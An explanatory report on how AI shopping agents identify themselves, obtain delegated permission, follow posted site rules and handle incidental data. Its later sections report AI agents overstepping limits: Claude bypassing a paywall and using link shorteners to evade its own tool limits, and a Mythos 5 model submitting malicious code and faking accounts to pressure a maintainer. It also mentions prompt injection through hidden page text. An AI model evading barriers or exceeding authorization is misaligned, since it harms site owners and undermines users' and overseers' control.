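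An agent that wants to identify itself usually does so in the user-agent string. Any program can send any string, so a scraper can call itself ChatGPT-User to get better treatment or shift blame to OpenAI. A site may also use the string to decide how to display a page, so an agent built on Chrome may need to present itself as Chrome for the page to work.

Operators can publish the IP addresses their agents use, and a site can then check that a request came from one of them. But many operators rent machines from cloud companies, which own the addresses and may rent them to others. Some operators publish no addresses. Staufer and colleagues found that Anthropic documented three user-agent names for its Claude services but no fixed addresses, so a site that received a request from "Claude-User" could not use the address to confirm that it came from Anthropic. An operator could also agree on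 a secret password with a site, but it would have to arrange this with every site on the web.

### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent sign its requests, so that a site can check which service sent them instead of taking the sender's word for it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, wrote the draft of 1 September 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

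The method uses pairs of keys. The operator keeps a private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone can check those signatures with the matching public key, but nobody can make new ones with it. A visit proceeds as follows:

1. The operator publishes its public keys in a key directory, normally a file at a standard location on its own website. Each key has an identifier computed from the key itself.
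2. The agent adds a Signature-Agent header to its request. A header is a line of information that accompanies a web request, and this one gives the address where the site can find the keys.
3. The agent chooses which parts of the request to sign. It must sign the site's host name or the full address of the page, along with the Signature-Agent header.
4. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, the key's identifier and the label "web-bot-auth", and then signs all of this with the private key. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours.
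5. The site fetches the key directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks out the key with the right identifier.
6. The site reconstructs the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature and the times. The request then counts as verified, as invalid, or as unverified if the site could not get the information it needed.

The site has to record which address supplied each key. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key on its own website, then send a request signed with that key whose Signature-Agent header names a respected operator. A site that searched every key it had collected would find the attacker's key, accept the signature and credit the visit to the respected operator. The operator could not detect this, because the site would never contact the operator's directory.

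### One request, line by line

In this example, the washing-machine agent requests a product page on the morning of 5 December 2026. The names are invented, and dots replace the rest of two long strings.

```
GET /washing-machines/model-42 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
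    created=1796461200;expires=1796461260;
    keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNFx5Bj...:
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET` and the path after it | The agent wants to read one product page |
| `Host` | The shop's host name, which appears in the signed list as `@authority` |
| `Signature-Agent` | The website on which the operator publishes its keys |
| The list in brackets | The signature covers the host name, the method (`GET`), the path and the Signature-Agent header |
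| `created` and `expires` | The agent signed at 09:00 UTC, and the signature lasts one minute; both times count seconds from the start of 1970 |
| `keyid` | The key in the directory that the shop should use |
| `tag` | The signature follows Web Bot Auth |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone holding the private key for a public key published at operator.example signed the request's method, host name and path. The shop can then use that address to recognise the same operator in later requests, even after its keys change, and to limit or block it.

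The signature does not prove that operator.example is honest or show which company is behind the name. It also does not cover the user, her permission or what will happen to the page afterwards. An agent can add a signed statement of its purpose. The statement may still be false, but the signature makes it easier to trace. An operator with a bad reputation can start again under a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

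The request may also be a copy, since anyone who intercepted it could resend it until it expired. In this example, the copy would only fetch the same page within the same minute. If the agent had signed just the host name, which the draft permits, a thief could attach the signature to any request to the shop, including an order. An order's contents are in the request body, which none of the parts signed above cover. An agent that buys something should therefore also sign a digest, a short fingerprint of the body that changes if anyone alters the order.

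The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key, so the operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies. The draft's sample directory allows sites to keep a copy for a day.

Signing suits agents that run in an operator's cloud, where the private key never leaves the operator's machines. It is more awkward for an agent in the user's own browser, the design that the August ruling favours. If the operator put the same key in every copy of its browser, somebody would extract it and sign as the operator. A separate key for each browser would let sites track its user, which Meunier and Major warn against. The operator's server could instead sign each request and pass the signature to the browser. The operator would then learn every address the agent visits, though an operator that receives screenshots already learns much of this.

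A site can't tell from a missing signature whether a person or a bot sent a request, because most requests from both are unsigned. It has to use other methods to find undeclared agents.

### Delegation credentials

Some operators rent cloud browsers from another company. Meunier and Major show how both companies can sign the same request, with the browser company's signature covering the agent's. The shop can then tell that the browser company forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorized the browser company to act, or whether any user authorized the agent. Their draft leaves delegation to a separate specification.

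South and colleagues proposed a way to fill this gap in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They build on the OAuth standard for limited account access and on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets one service vouch for a user's identity to another. People use OpenID Connect when they sign in to a shop with their Google account. The design has three digitally signed records, or tokens:

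- A user ID token comes from the service that checked the user's login, and identifies her.
- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its maker, abilities and limits.
- A delegation token refers to both of the others and sets out what this user allows this agent to do, and for how long. The user signs it.

The agent presents the delegation token when it asks the platform to do something. The platform checks the signatures, confirms that the token connects this user with this agent, and makes sure that it has neither expired nor been revoked. Then it compares the requested action with the permissions. For the washing machine, the permissions could look like this:

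| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| User | The customer's account at the shop |
| Agent | This agent, from this operator |
| Allowed | Search the catalogue; place one order for a washing machine; deliver to the saved address |
| Not allowed | View past orders; change the address or password |
| Ends | After one order, after seven days, or when the customer revokes it |

This avoids the risks of lending the agent her password. The shop also gets a record that she authorized a purchase, which helps if she later disputes the order.

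Somebody has to turn her instructions into such permissions. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate ordinary sentences into formal access rules for a person to review. Some of the meaning will be lost in translation. A shop's computer can check that the order contains one washing machine, but probably not that the machine is "quiet". Permissions can stop an agent from taking the wrong kind of action, but the agent must still use its judgement to choose the machine.

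A valid credential also doesn't protect against an agent that somebody has tricked. In an attack known as prompt injection, hidden text on a product page might cause the agent to order a worse machine, and the order would still fall within its permissions. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses to prompt injection in two of the five browser agents in the Index.

The larger obstacle is that a delegation token has no effect unless the platform agrees to read it. A shop could accept signed requests from agents but refuse all delegation tokens and still require customers to click for themselves.

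### Pseudonyms that change from site to site

A full delegation token names the user, which is reasonable for an order but excessive for a price check. Price checks and similar requests appear to be far more common than orders. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that most of the agent requests one company observed in a month went to product and search pages rather than checkout.

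A pairwise pseudonymous identifier lets a platform recognise a returning user without learning who she is. It is "pairwise" because each combination of user and platform has its own identifier. OpenID Connect already includes a version, which a login service can calculate as

*identifier = H(platform, account, secret)*

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length that nobody can practically reverse. Only the service that issues the identifiers has the secret. If the washing-machine customer's agent visits the same shop twice, the formula gives the same result. At a second shop the first input changes, so the result is completely different and the two shops cannot match their records by comparing identifiers.

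Like a number plate, the identifier can be traced to a responsible person without making their name public. It gives more protection than a plate, because a car has the same plate on every street and a network of cameras can follow it. The identifier would be different in each system the agent enters, but the issuing service could still find the owner.

The secret is essential because a shop that received a plain hash of a customer's email address could hash every address on its own customer list and look for a match. If the operator sent every shop the same hash, the shops could also combine their records. Rijo describes a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site take action against one account behind a shared agent without punishing every customer for one fraudster. Its effect on privacy depends on whether the value changes from site to site and contains a secret.

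Pseudonyms have their own weaknesses. A user whom a shop has banned can return under a new pseudonym if her operator lets her open another account, so the operator has to limit accounts or pass on bans. The operator also knows the user behind every pseudonym, and a court could order it to reveal who she is. Pseudonyms also hide less when the operator is very small. If it has only three customers, anyone who knows which operator runs the agent can narrow the user down to three people.

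### The washing-machine purchase with all three

These proofs fit different stages of the errand, and the agent need not present all of them from the start.

| Stage | What the agent presents | What the shop learns | What the shop need not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading thirty product pages | A signed request for each page | Which operator's key signed it | Anything about the user |
| Returning the next day to check stock | Signed requests and a pairwise identifier | The same user of the same operator is back | Her name, and where else she has looked |
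| Ordering | A signed request that covers the order, and a delegation token | Her account, and her permission to buy one machine | Her 600-euro limit, if her card enforces it |
| Cancelling the delegation | Nothing; the customer revokes the token | The agent may no longer act for her | Her reason |

The pseudonym stops protecting her at the third stage. The shop needs an address to deliver a washing machine, and once the agent orders under her account, the shop can connect the earlier visits to her name. If she wants to keep those visits separate from her name, the agent must use a new identifier when it logs in, and even then the shop could guess from the timing that the visits were hers. She is in much the same position as a customer who browses without logging in and then signs in to pay.

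If the agent ordered a machine 62 centimetres wide when the customer had asked for no more than 60, every proof would still be valid. The records would help to settle who pays, because they would show that the customer authorized an order and that the agent placed it. The shop could hold her to the purchase, subject to any right to return it, and she could take her complaint to the operator. Without the records, the shop might suspect a stolen account, and the customer might claim that she never ordered anything.

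### Could key registries become choke points?

Any operator with a website can publish keys, and a site can check them without joining a scheme or knowing the operator beforehand. The protocol itself therefore gives little cause for some people's fear that signatures will let a few companies decide which agents can use the web. Meunier and Major describe one proposed registry as a list of key directories, from which a site still fetches the keys itself, so an operator that dropped off the list would still have valid signatures.

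The risk arises in the next step, when a site decides which operators to trust. A fraudster can register a new website and sign its requests as easily as an honest start-up can. A small shop has no time to investigate unfamiliar operators, so it will probably adopt someone else's list of good ones. Companies that filter traffic, such as Cloudflare, are well placed to supply that list, and one of Cloudflare's employees helped write the draft. An operator missing from Cloudflare's list could lose access to thousands of sites at once, even though none of the sites' owners had made any decision about it.

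Concentration could also arise in other ways. A new coalition plans to take agent identity to the IETF, but Rijo reports that its members are unnamed, which makes it hard to judge whose interests it will serve. A public regulator could keep a register instead, although registration might then become a condition of using the web.

Signatures are still worth having because without them sites rely on IP addresses and guesswork, which also favour large and familiar operators. The danger is manageable if nobody turns a list of known operators into a list of permitted ones. A site could give an unfamiliar operator that signs its requests a small allowance, perhaps a few dozen pages a day, and raise it as the operator builds a record. The allowance would have to start small because new addresses are cheap. Companies that publish lists should explain their criteria and let operators challenge a refusal,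 and sites should be able to choose between lists.

### Adoption in late 2026

Signed requests are in use but far from common. The September text is a working draft that expires on 5 March 2027 unless the IETF renews or replaces it, and its details are still changing. For example, some operators still send the Signature-Agent header in an older format, which sites may accept or reject. On 1 December, International Business Times' *Design Your Agent for the Messy, Human-First Web* (2026) called the adoption of standards for an agent-ready web "patchy at best".

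Agents run into barriers even where they are welcome. Muse has encountered human verification prompts at Walmart, although Walmart is a partner, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have started developing an open standard for how agents and businesses communicate. Delegation credentials are less developed than signatures, since the Web Bot Auth draft does not cover them.

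Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, three weeks after Amazon's block, without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, noticed the signatures and found them on only a few requests. By November, Muse was sending most of the agent requests that the security company in Southern's report observed. Partial signing helps a shop confirm that some visits are genuine but gives it little protection against impostors, because refusing every unsigned request that appeared to come from Muse would also turn away most of the real ones.

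## Posted rules and the duty to stop at a barrier

A shop that recognises an agent still needs a way to give it rules, and the operator needs to know which of those rules the agent must follow. The terms of service bind the customer as a contract, and any limits they validly place on her also apply to her agent. Sites also publish rules meant only for software, in files that most people never open. Other duties, such as not overloading the server, are too obvious to post.

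An agent should obey a posted rule if it can find and read the rule, the rule clearly covers its visit, and the rule protects something the owner may reasonably protect, such as the stock or other customers. Posting alone does not make a rule binding, so an agent would have no duty to obey a shop's rule that agents must leave five-star reviews. But operators will tend to judge what is reasonable in their own favour, so while they may argue with an owner about a bad rule, their agents may not force a barrier that enforces it.

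### How robots.txt works

Robots.txt is the oldest of these files. The practice began in 1994 and became a formal standard in 2022, as Calvano recounts in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025). A site puts the file at a fixed address, and a well-behaved bot reads it before fetching anything else. The washing machine shop's file might contain this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Disallow: /checkout/

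User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Each group of rules starts with the name of a bot, and the asterisk stands for every bot that has no group of its own. Most bots may fetch the product pages but nothing whose address on the site begins with /account/ or /checkout/. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, may fetch nothing, because every address begins with a slash. A bot with its own group ignores the general one, so if the shop added a group to allow a particular bot, it would have to repeat the two bans there to keep that bot out of the account and checkout pages.

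A robots.txt file neither authorizes a bot to fetch a page nor prevents it from doing so. The 2022 standard, "Robots Exclusion Protocol" (Koster et al.), states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization".

Many of these files also reveal little about what the owner thinks of agents. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells web-scraping services, found that 12.7% of sites banned AI crawlers by name, another 27.2% used the asterisk to ban all bots, and only 1.8% explicitly allowed AI crawlers. Some of the blanket bans probably predate AI agents, so an operator cannot tell from such a ban whether the owner objects to a customer's assistant.

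### Reading without buying

A shop may want agents to compare its machines but leave the buying to people. Its robots.txt file can only list addresses, and reading and buying often happen at the same address. The product page shows the price and also has the "buy now" button, so the shop cannot put the button off limits without also stopping compliant agents from reading the price. Disallowing /checkout/ helps if every purchase goes through separate pages there, but it also stops those agents from looking up the delivery charge. The shop also cannot use robots.txt to set conditions, such as letting an agent order only after the customer has confirmed the price.

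Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a second file for rules about actions, called agent-permissions.json. JSON is a common text format for data that programs exchange. The shop would put the file at a standard address and could link a different version from any page that needed its own rules. This example adapts their format to the washing machine shop and leaves out the block that records the file's version, date and author:

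```
{
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#buy-now", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Reserve stock for a user who has not asked to buy." }
  ]
}
```

The "verb" is an action, and the "selector" picks out parts of the page by the labels web designers already use to style them. Here an agent may read everything but needs a person's confirmation before it presses the button labelled "buy-now". To let agents read but not buy, the shop would change "allowed" to "false" in the rule for that button. It could also cap clicks per hour or limit an action to certain times of day.

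The guidelines cover behaviour that no single button controls. In one of Marro and colleagues' examples, a site requires agents to add "_bot" to the username of any account they create. A site can also use the file to direct agents to a programming interface, which Marro and colleagues consider better in nearly all cases.

The button rules are more dependable than the guidelines. The software that drives an agent's browser can check each click against the file and block forbidden ones, whatever the AI model outputs. Marro and colleagues wrote a program library that makes this check possible. The guidelines only go into the model's prompt, and the model may misread them or fail to follow them. A hostile site could also use them to insert its own instructions, so Marro and colleagues want agents to treat the whole file as untrusted text.

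Compliance would be voluntary, as it is with robots.txt. Marro and colleagues suspect that many agents would obey if sites gave them usable rules, and they expect sites to block less in return. They think the file suits shops, government portals and booking sites better than sites that depend on advertising, which lose revenue even when an agent behaves perfectly. The file would also do little for a shop that wants to keep out all outside agents, as Amazon wanted to keep out Muse.

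The IETF, the standards body behind the work on signed requests, has a separate project called AIPREF on how content may be used after a program has collected it, for example whether a developer may train a model on it. The working group has drafted a short vocabulary for such preferences and a way to attach them to a page or to the rules in robots.txt. A publisher could let a bot fetch its articles for a search index but not for training. The group missed its original target of August 2025 and ended that year with drafts but no standard. Marro and colleagues treat the project as a complement to their own, because a preference about training does not cover whether an agent may press a button.

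### Pages fetched at a user's request

Robots.txt was plainly meant for crawlers, but it is less clear whether it covers page fetchers. PPC Land describes a page fetcher as an agent that loads a single page in real time because a chatbot decided it needed that page to answer a person's question.

Three of the largest operators differ on whether robots.txt applies to bots that fetch pages at a user's request. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI says the file may not apply to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page. Google's developer documentation says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file for the same reason. Anthropic says its bots honour robots.txt and that site owners can use it to block Claude-User, which fetches pages for people who use Claude. A robots.txt ban on all bots can therefore keep out one company's assistant but not another that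 does the same job.

OpenAI and Google have a reasonable argument, since the 2022 standard is about "automatic clients known as crawlers". Nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before opening a link someone has clicked, and a program that fetches one page for one person does something similar. Bandara and colleagues' human-proxy principle also supports their argument, because the user could have read the page herself.

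Often, though, the user does not ask for a particular page. She asks which washing machine is quietest, and the assistant chooses ten sites to open. This makes the assistant less like a browser than when she pastes in an address. Each site also loses more than it would to a browser, because she reads the answer in the chat window and may never see the site.

It also matters whether a ban names the bot. An operator can fairly call an asterisk rule unclear, because the owner may have written it years before chatbots could fetch anything. But ChatGPT-User exists to fetch pages for users, so an owner who bans it by name must mean to ban those fetches. OpenAI's reason for disregarding robots.txt therefore fails on sites that name ChatGPT-User, and Search Engine Journal reports that more sites disallow it than any other AI bot of its kind.

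A ban that names an agent can still be unreasonable, particularly when a large platform admits the same customer without her agent. If the agent obeys the ban, she can usually open a public page herself with one click. The ban is a greater burden on a blind user who relies on the assistant to read pages to her, and a site that bans fetchers ought to give her another way to access its pages.

Anthropic's policy is better for site owners but puts the company at a disadvantage. If Claude leaves out shops that refuse it and ChatGPT does not, ChatGPT may give the fuller answer. A voluntary rule is hard to sustain when operators that break it have the better product.

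### How often bots comply

In 2025 researchers changed the robots.txt file on their own institution's websites and observed how 130 self-declared bots responded over 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. Because the researchers varied the rules themselves, they could partly distinguish bots that obeyed a ban from bots that would not have visited the forbidden pages anyway. The study covered only one institution's sites, and commercial sites may attract different bots.

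TollBit has figures from many more sites. It sells publishers a paywall for bots, so it benefits if they conclude that robots.txt does not work. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports TollBit's results for the end of 2025, and PPC Land reports those for the first half of 2026.

| Period | What TollBit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | Requests by AI bots that bypassed robots.txt | 13.26% |
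| Fourth quarter of 2025 | How often AI bots ignored robots.txt | About 30% on average, up to 42% for ChatGPT-User |
| First half of 2026 | Identified AI page fetchers that reached disallowed pages on European sites | About 15% |

The last figure covers only page fetchers on European sites, so it does not show that compliance improved in 2026. The average also combines very different rates. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites whose files named them. ChatGPT-User did so on the largest number of sites, which may partly reflect how many people use ChatGPT.

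TollBit counts a user-requested fetch of a disallowed page as a bypass, but under OpenAI's interpretation, robots.txt may not apply to such fetches. Some of the apparent disobedience is therefore a disagreement about what the rule covers. That disagreement explains little of the European figure of nearly half, because those sites had named the bots.

The counts also leave out many scrapers because, as Digiday points out, sites cannot distinguish them from human visitors. The real rate of disobedience is therefore probably higher. Many site owners have stopped relying on posted requests. TollBit found that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose by 336% in the year to mid-2025.

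### Duties that nobody needs to post

About a quarter of the sites in Zyte's survey had no robots.txt file at all. An agent on such a site still has duties.

An agent should keep the load it puts on a site reasonable. This duty falls mainly on the operator, because only the operator knows how many copies of the agent are visiting the same site. No single limit fits every site, since a village repair shop's server can handle far less than Amazon's. But an agent can slow down when it notices pages taking longer and longer to arrive.

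An agent should also stay within its task. An agent buying a washing machine should not enter the shop's supplier pages, even if the shop carelessly left a link to them. This duty matters most when the agent sends something. Reading an unnecessary page usually does little damage, but someone may act on a form the agent submits.

Once a platform has refused an agent, the agent should not try another name, internet address or entrance to get the same thing. This duty is stricter than the duty to obey posted rules, because it holds even when the platform is wrong. An agent seldom knows why it was refused, and by carrying on it may harm people whom neither it nor its user knows about. If it stops, the user usually loses some time and can do the job herself or go elsewhere. Copies of an agent also share the same AI model, so they are likely to repeat one misjudgement on thousands of sites.

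Websites fail often, and an agent that gave up at every fault would be of little use, so it has to tell a refusal from an obstacle. By one test, the agent should stop if its next attempt would succeed only because the site failed to recognise it or failed to check something it was meant to check.

### A broken login page

The washing machine customer asks her agent when her order will arrive. The shop's page loads, but the login button does nothing. The agent notices that each order has a numbered web address and that the page for her order opens without a login.

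The agent should not use the page, even though the order is the customer's and nobody has refused the agent anything. The shop uses the login to check who is asking, and it still wants that check when the button is broken. The page opened only because the check failed. The agent may reload the login page, try again in an hour, or use the shop's app if the customer has allowed that. It should also tell her that the address opens without a login so that she can warn the shop, because anyone else could read her order the same way.

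### An error message

Web servers send a numbered code with each reply, and the code gives an agent a reasonable first guess at what has happened.

| Reply | Usual meaning | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Not Found | The server has no page at this address | Look for the page through the site's own menus or search |
| 500 Internal Server Error | Something on the server has broken | Try again a few times, at growing intervals |
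| 429 Too Many Requests | The server refuses for now | Wait as long as the server specifies, then go more slowly |
| 402 Payment Required | The site wants money | Pay if the user has approved it, otherwise stop |
| 403 Forbidden | The server refuses | Stop and tell the user |

HTTP status codes are not always accurate. A security filter may send a 403 to a paying customer's agent by mistake, and some sites refuse a request by reporting that the page does not exist. An agent in doubt can repeat the request once under the same name and from the same address, because that gives the site a fair chance to refuse again. If the agent instead presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and the page loads, it has good evidence that the site objected to it, but it has already evaded that objection.

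### A ban that the user thinks unlawful

Suppose the shop admits its own agent but blocks the customer's, and she believes this breaks competition law. She may be right, and if every operator obeyed every ban, courts would have fewer chances to strike down the bad ones. Perplexity kept its agent shopping on Amazon against Amazon's wishes, and the appeals court later lifted the injunction against Perplexity.

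An operator can contest a ban without evading it. After LinkedIn told hiQ to stop collecting public profiles, hiQ sued to keep its access. The customer can complain to a regulator and use the shop herself in the meantime. An operator that is sure of its case might even continue after a refusal, if it does so openly, under its own name, and accepts the court's decision. If Perplexity disguised its agent, as Amazon alleged, it was not making an open challenge.

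Only a person or company that can be held responsible should decide to defy a ban. An agent should not defy one merely because its user considers it void, since a fraudster would tell the agent the same thing. The hardest case is a service with a deadline and no substitute, such as a tax office that blocks agents on the last day for filing. Most people can still file by hand. The tax office has to provide another way to file for someone who cannot, and her agent can help most by warning her early enough to ask for it.

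### The Georgia vote counts

Parties sometimes still disagree afterwards about whether there was a barrier. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall on its own initiative to reach vote data from the US state of Georgia (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*). Claude had requested an access token and used it to query a dashboard whose data normally costs a fee. It obtained only total vote counts and neither read nor changed any voter registration records, according to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*.

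Georgia officials disputed that Claude had bypassed anything. They said the information was available on the state's free public Data Hub (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data*, 2026).

Both accounts could be true, because the same figures can be free in one place and cost money in another. Whether Claude had a duty to stop depends on what it had reason to believe at the time. If it knew about the fee and bypassed it, it failed to respect a refusal, even if the figures were free elsewhere. If the server gave a token to any program that requested one and showed no sign of a fee, there was no refusal to respect. If Claude was unsure, it could have looked for a free copy or asked the person it was working for. Owners have some responsibility too, since giving every program a token is a poor way to tell visitors that they have to pay.

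### Three reports of agents that did not stop

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes similar behaviour on other organisations' websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

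Some of these cases came from Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, so a platform cannot dismiss the problem as a product of artificial tests. In the link-shortening cases, Claude got around a limit on its own tool, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on operators to restrain their agents.

A more serious case occurred in July, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI found no real-world harm. Stokel-Walker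 reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on OpenAI's models also took unauthorized actions online in AISI's evaluation.

AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A platform therefore learns little by asking an agent whether it understands the rules, because an agent can give the right answer and still break them.

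The July test does not show how often a shopping agent would misbehave. AISI told the model to hack something, deliberately left internet access on, and tested it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models. In a September report on related incidents, Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and noted that the models had sometimes tried to stop the task. Anthropic's assessment seems fair for outright attacks, but its October report suggests that smaller evasions are a more realistic concern for ordinary websites.

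In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then released a report on the incident, and two independent testing organisations published their own analyses of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

A platform is safe only if every agent stops at its barriers, and one operator can run thousands of agents. Agents that work together might also influence one another, in which case testing a single agent would make the group seem better behaved than it is.

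Both companies treated these events partly as a training problem. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic also paused some of its reinforcement learning and kept certain high-risk training environments closed until it had reviewed them by hand or improved its monitoring, Axios reports.

Better training may make agents more likely to stop, but operators can also enforce restrictions outside the model. The software that drives the browser can block a forbidden click even if the model has concluded that the shop is a simulation. This works only for restrictions that somebody has written down in advance. It would stop an agent from pressing the "buy now" button when the shop forbids it, but probably not from opening the unguarded order page, because the shop did not know that the page was open.

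## What an agent may record on the way

An agent that stops at every barrier still takes in a lot of incidental data, meaning information it does not need for its task. To press a "buy now" button, for example, it has to look at the surrounding page, which may show the customer's past orders or a stranger's review.

Whether an agent needs a fact can change from one screen to the next. The washing machine customer's address is irrelevant while her agent compares noise levels, but the agent needs it to arrange delivery. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts what appears on a phone's screen by whether the current task needs it, as well as by whether it looks private.

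Some incidental data concerns the user, such as her order history, and some concerns bystanders, such as the people who wrote the reviews. The rest is the platform's, such as the order in which a shop ranks its products. The distinction determines whose consent counts. The user may let an operator keep her order history, but she cannot consent for a reviewer or the shop.

### One purchase, screen by screen

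The table follows the agent through a purchase at an imaginary but ordinary shop. The agent works from screenshots, as Comet's Assistant does.

| Screen | What the task needs | What else the screenshot shows | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Prices, widths and noise levels | The shop's ranking; suggestions based on earlier purchases | The platform's and the user's |
| Reviews | Complaints about noise and breakdowns | Reviewers' names, photos of their kitchens, a remark about a sick child | Bystanders' |
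| Account page | That the customer is logged in | Past orders, including medicines | The user's |
| Address list | The customer's own address | The addresses of her mother and a former partner | Bystanders' |
| Payment page | That a card is on file | The card's last digits, a gift card balance | The user's |
| Any screen, if the agent captures the whole display | Nothing | A preview of a friend's message, a login code | Bystanders' and the user's |

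*Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the last row. A user asks an agent to help answer an email. A notification with a verification code appears on her desktop, and the code goes to the remote server with everything else.

Some agents read the accessibility tree instead of a screenshot. The tree is a structured description of everything on the screen, and screen readers also use it. According to Yu and colleagues, many agents send the whole tree to a server even when the task needs only a few entries, and the tree can include background windows and unrelated browser tabs.

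### Seeing, sending, keeping and reusing

"Collecting" data can mean four different acts, which need separate rules.

An agent sees a page when its software takes the page in. Like a person ordering by hand, an agent cannot avoid seeing some incidental data, but it can avoid opening pages it has no reason to open.

Sending means passing what the agent saw to the operator's servers, where the AI model usually runs. The operator's employees can then access the data, and so can anyone who breaks into the servers or gets a court order.

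Keeping a copy means storing it beyond the step for which the agent made it. Operators have good reasons to keep some records, since a customer who disputes an order may need proof of what her agent did. A log of actions is usually enough. An entry showing that the agent ordered a certain model for 579 euros at 09:14 is more useful in a dispute than a picture of the customer's address list.

Reusing data means using it for something other than the user's task, such as training a model, building an advertising profile or selling the data. The operator then uses a visit it justified by the user's task for its own benefit.

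An agent's design affects which of these acts anyone can prevent. If the model runs on the user's own computer, the agent need not send the operator anything. In a cloud browser, the page goes straight to the operator's machine, so seeing and sending happen together, and a filter on the user's device cannot remove anything before the operator receives it.

Comet falls between these designs. According to EFF's brief, it may send Perplexity's servers the user's instructions, information about the open page and any browsing history that seems relevant. It can see past purchases or full card numbers only if the user or the Assistant opens a page that shows them.

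The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade body that supported Amazon in court, said the data Perplexity had obtained included shopping history, payment information and delivery addresses. Both accounts can be true, because an agent has to open pages showing some of this data to complete a purchase. The Alliance also argued that nothing appeared to limit what Perplexity collected or how it used the data. That complaint is partly about keeping and reusing data, so evidence about what Comet sends during a purchase cannot settle it.

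### Experiments on what agents take and pass on

*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) recorded the network traffic of ten popular AI browser assistants, which are extensions that answer questions about the page a user is viewing. Some can also fill in forms. Nine of the ten relied on remote servers to answer. On private pages, some assistants sent part of the page and others sent all of it. One assistant, Merlin, also sent what users had typed into forms. In the tests, this included health records from a university portal and a social security number entered on a US tax website.

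Most of those assistants did less than today's agents, and their makers may have changed them since. The audit shows that software with browser access can collect far more data than it needs to answer a question, but it does not show how much current shopping agents collect.

Shen and colleagues tested a remedy: a filter on the phone that lets through only what the task needs. They planted private details in apps, gave an agent 28 tasks, and scored how much of the planted material someone could infer from what the agent sent to a remote model, excluding details the task required. With ordinary screenshots, the weighted leakage rate on successful runs was 0.766. Anonymising the text lowered it only to 0.752, because pictures and other visual clues remained. The filter lowered it to 0.268.

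The filter reduced the number of tasks the agent completed from 77 to 64 in a separate test of 116 ordinary phone tasks. The researchers measured the leakage rates on screens where they had planted material that could leak, so the rates do not show how often real screens contain such material.

Yu and colleagues built a similar filter for accessibility trees. A small model on the user's device gives each element of the screen two scores from 0 to 10, *n* for how necessary it is to the task and *s* for how sensitive it is. Each score has a threshold, *τ*, and the filter then applies a fixed rule:

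- If *n* < *τₙ*, it removes the element.
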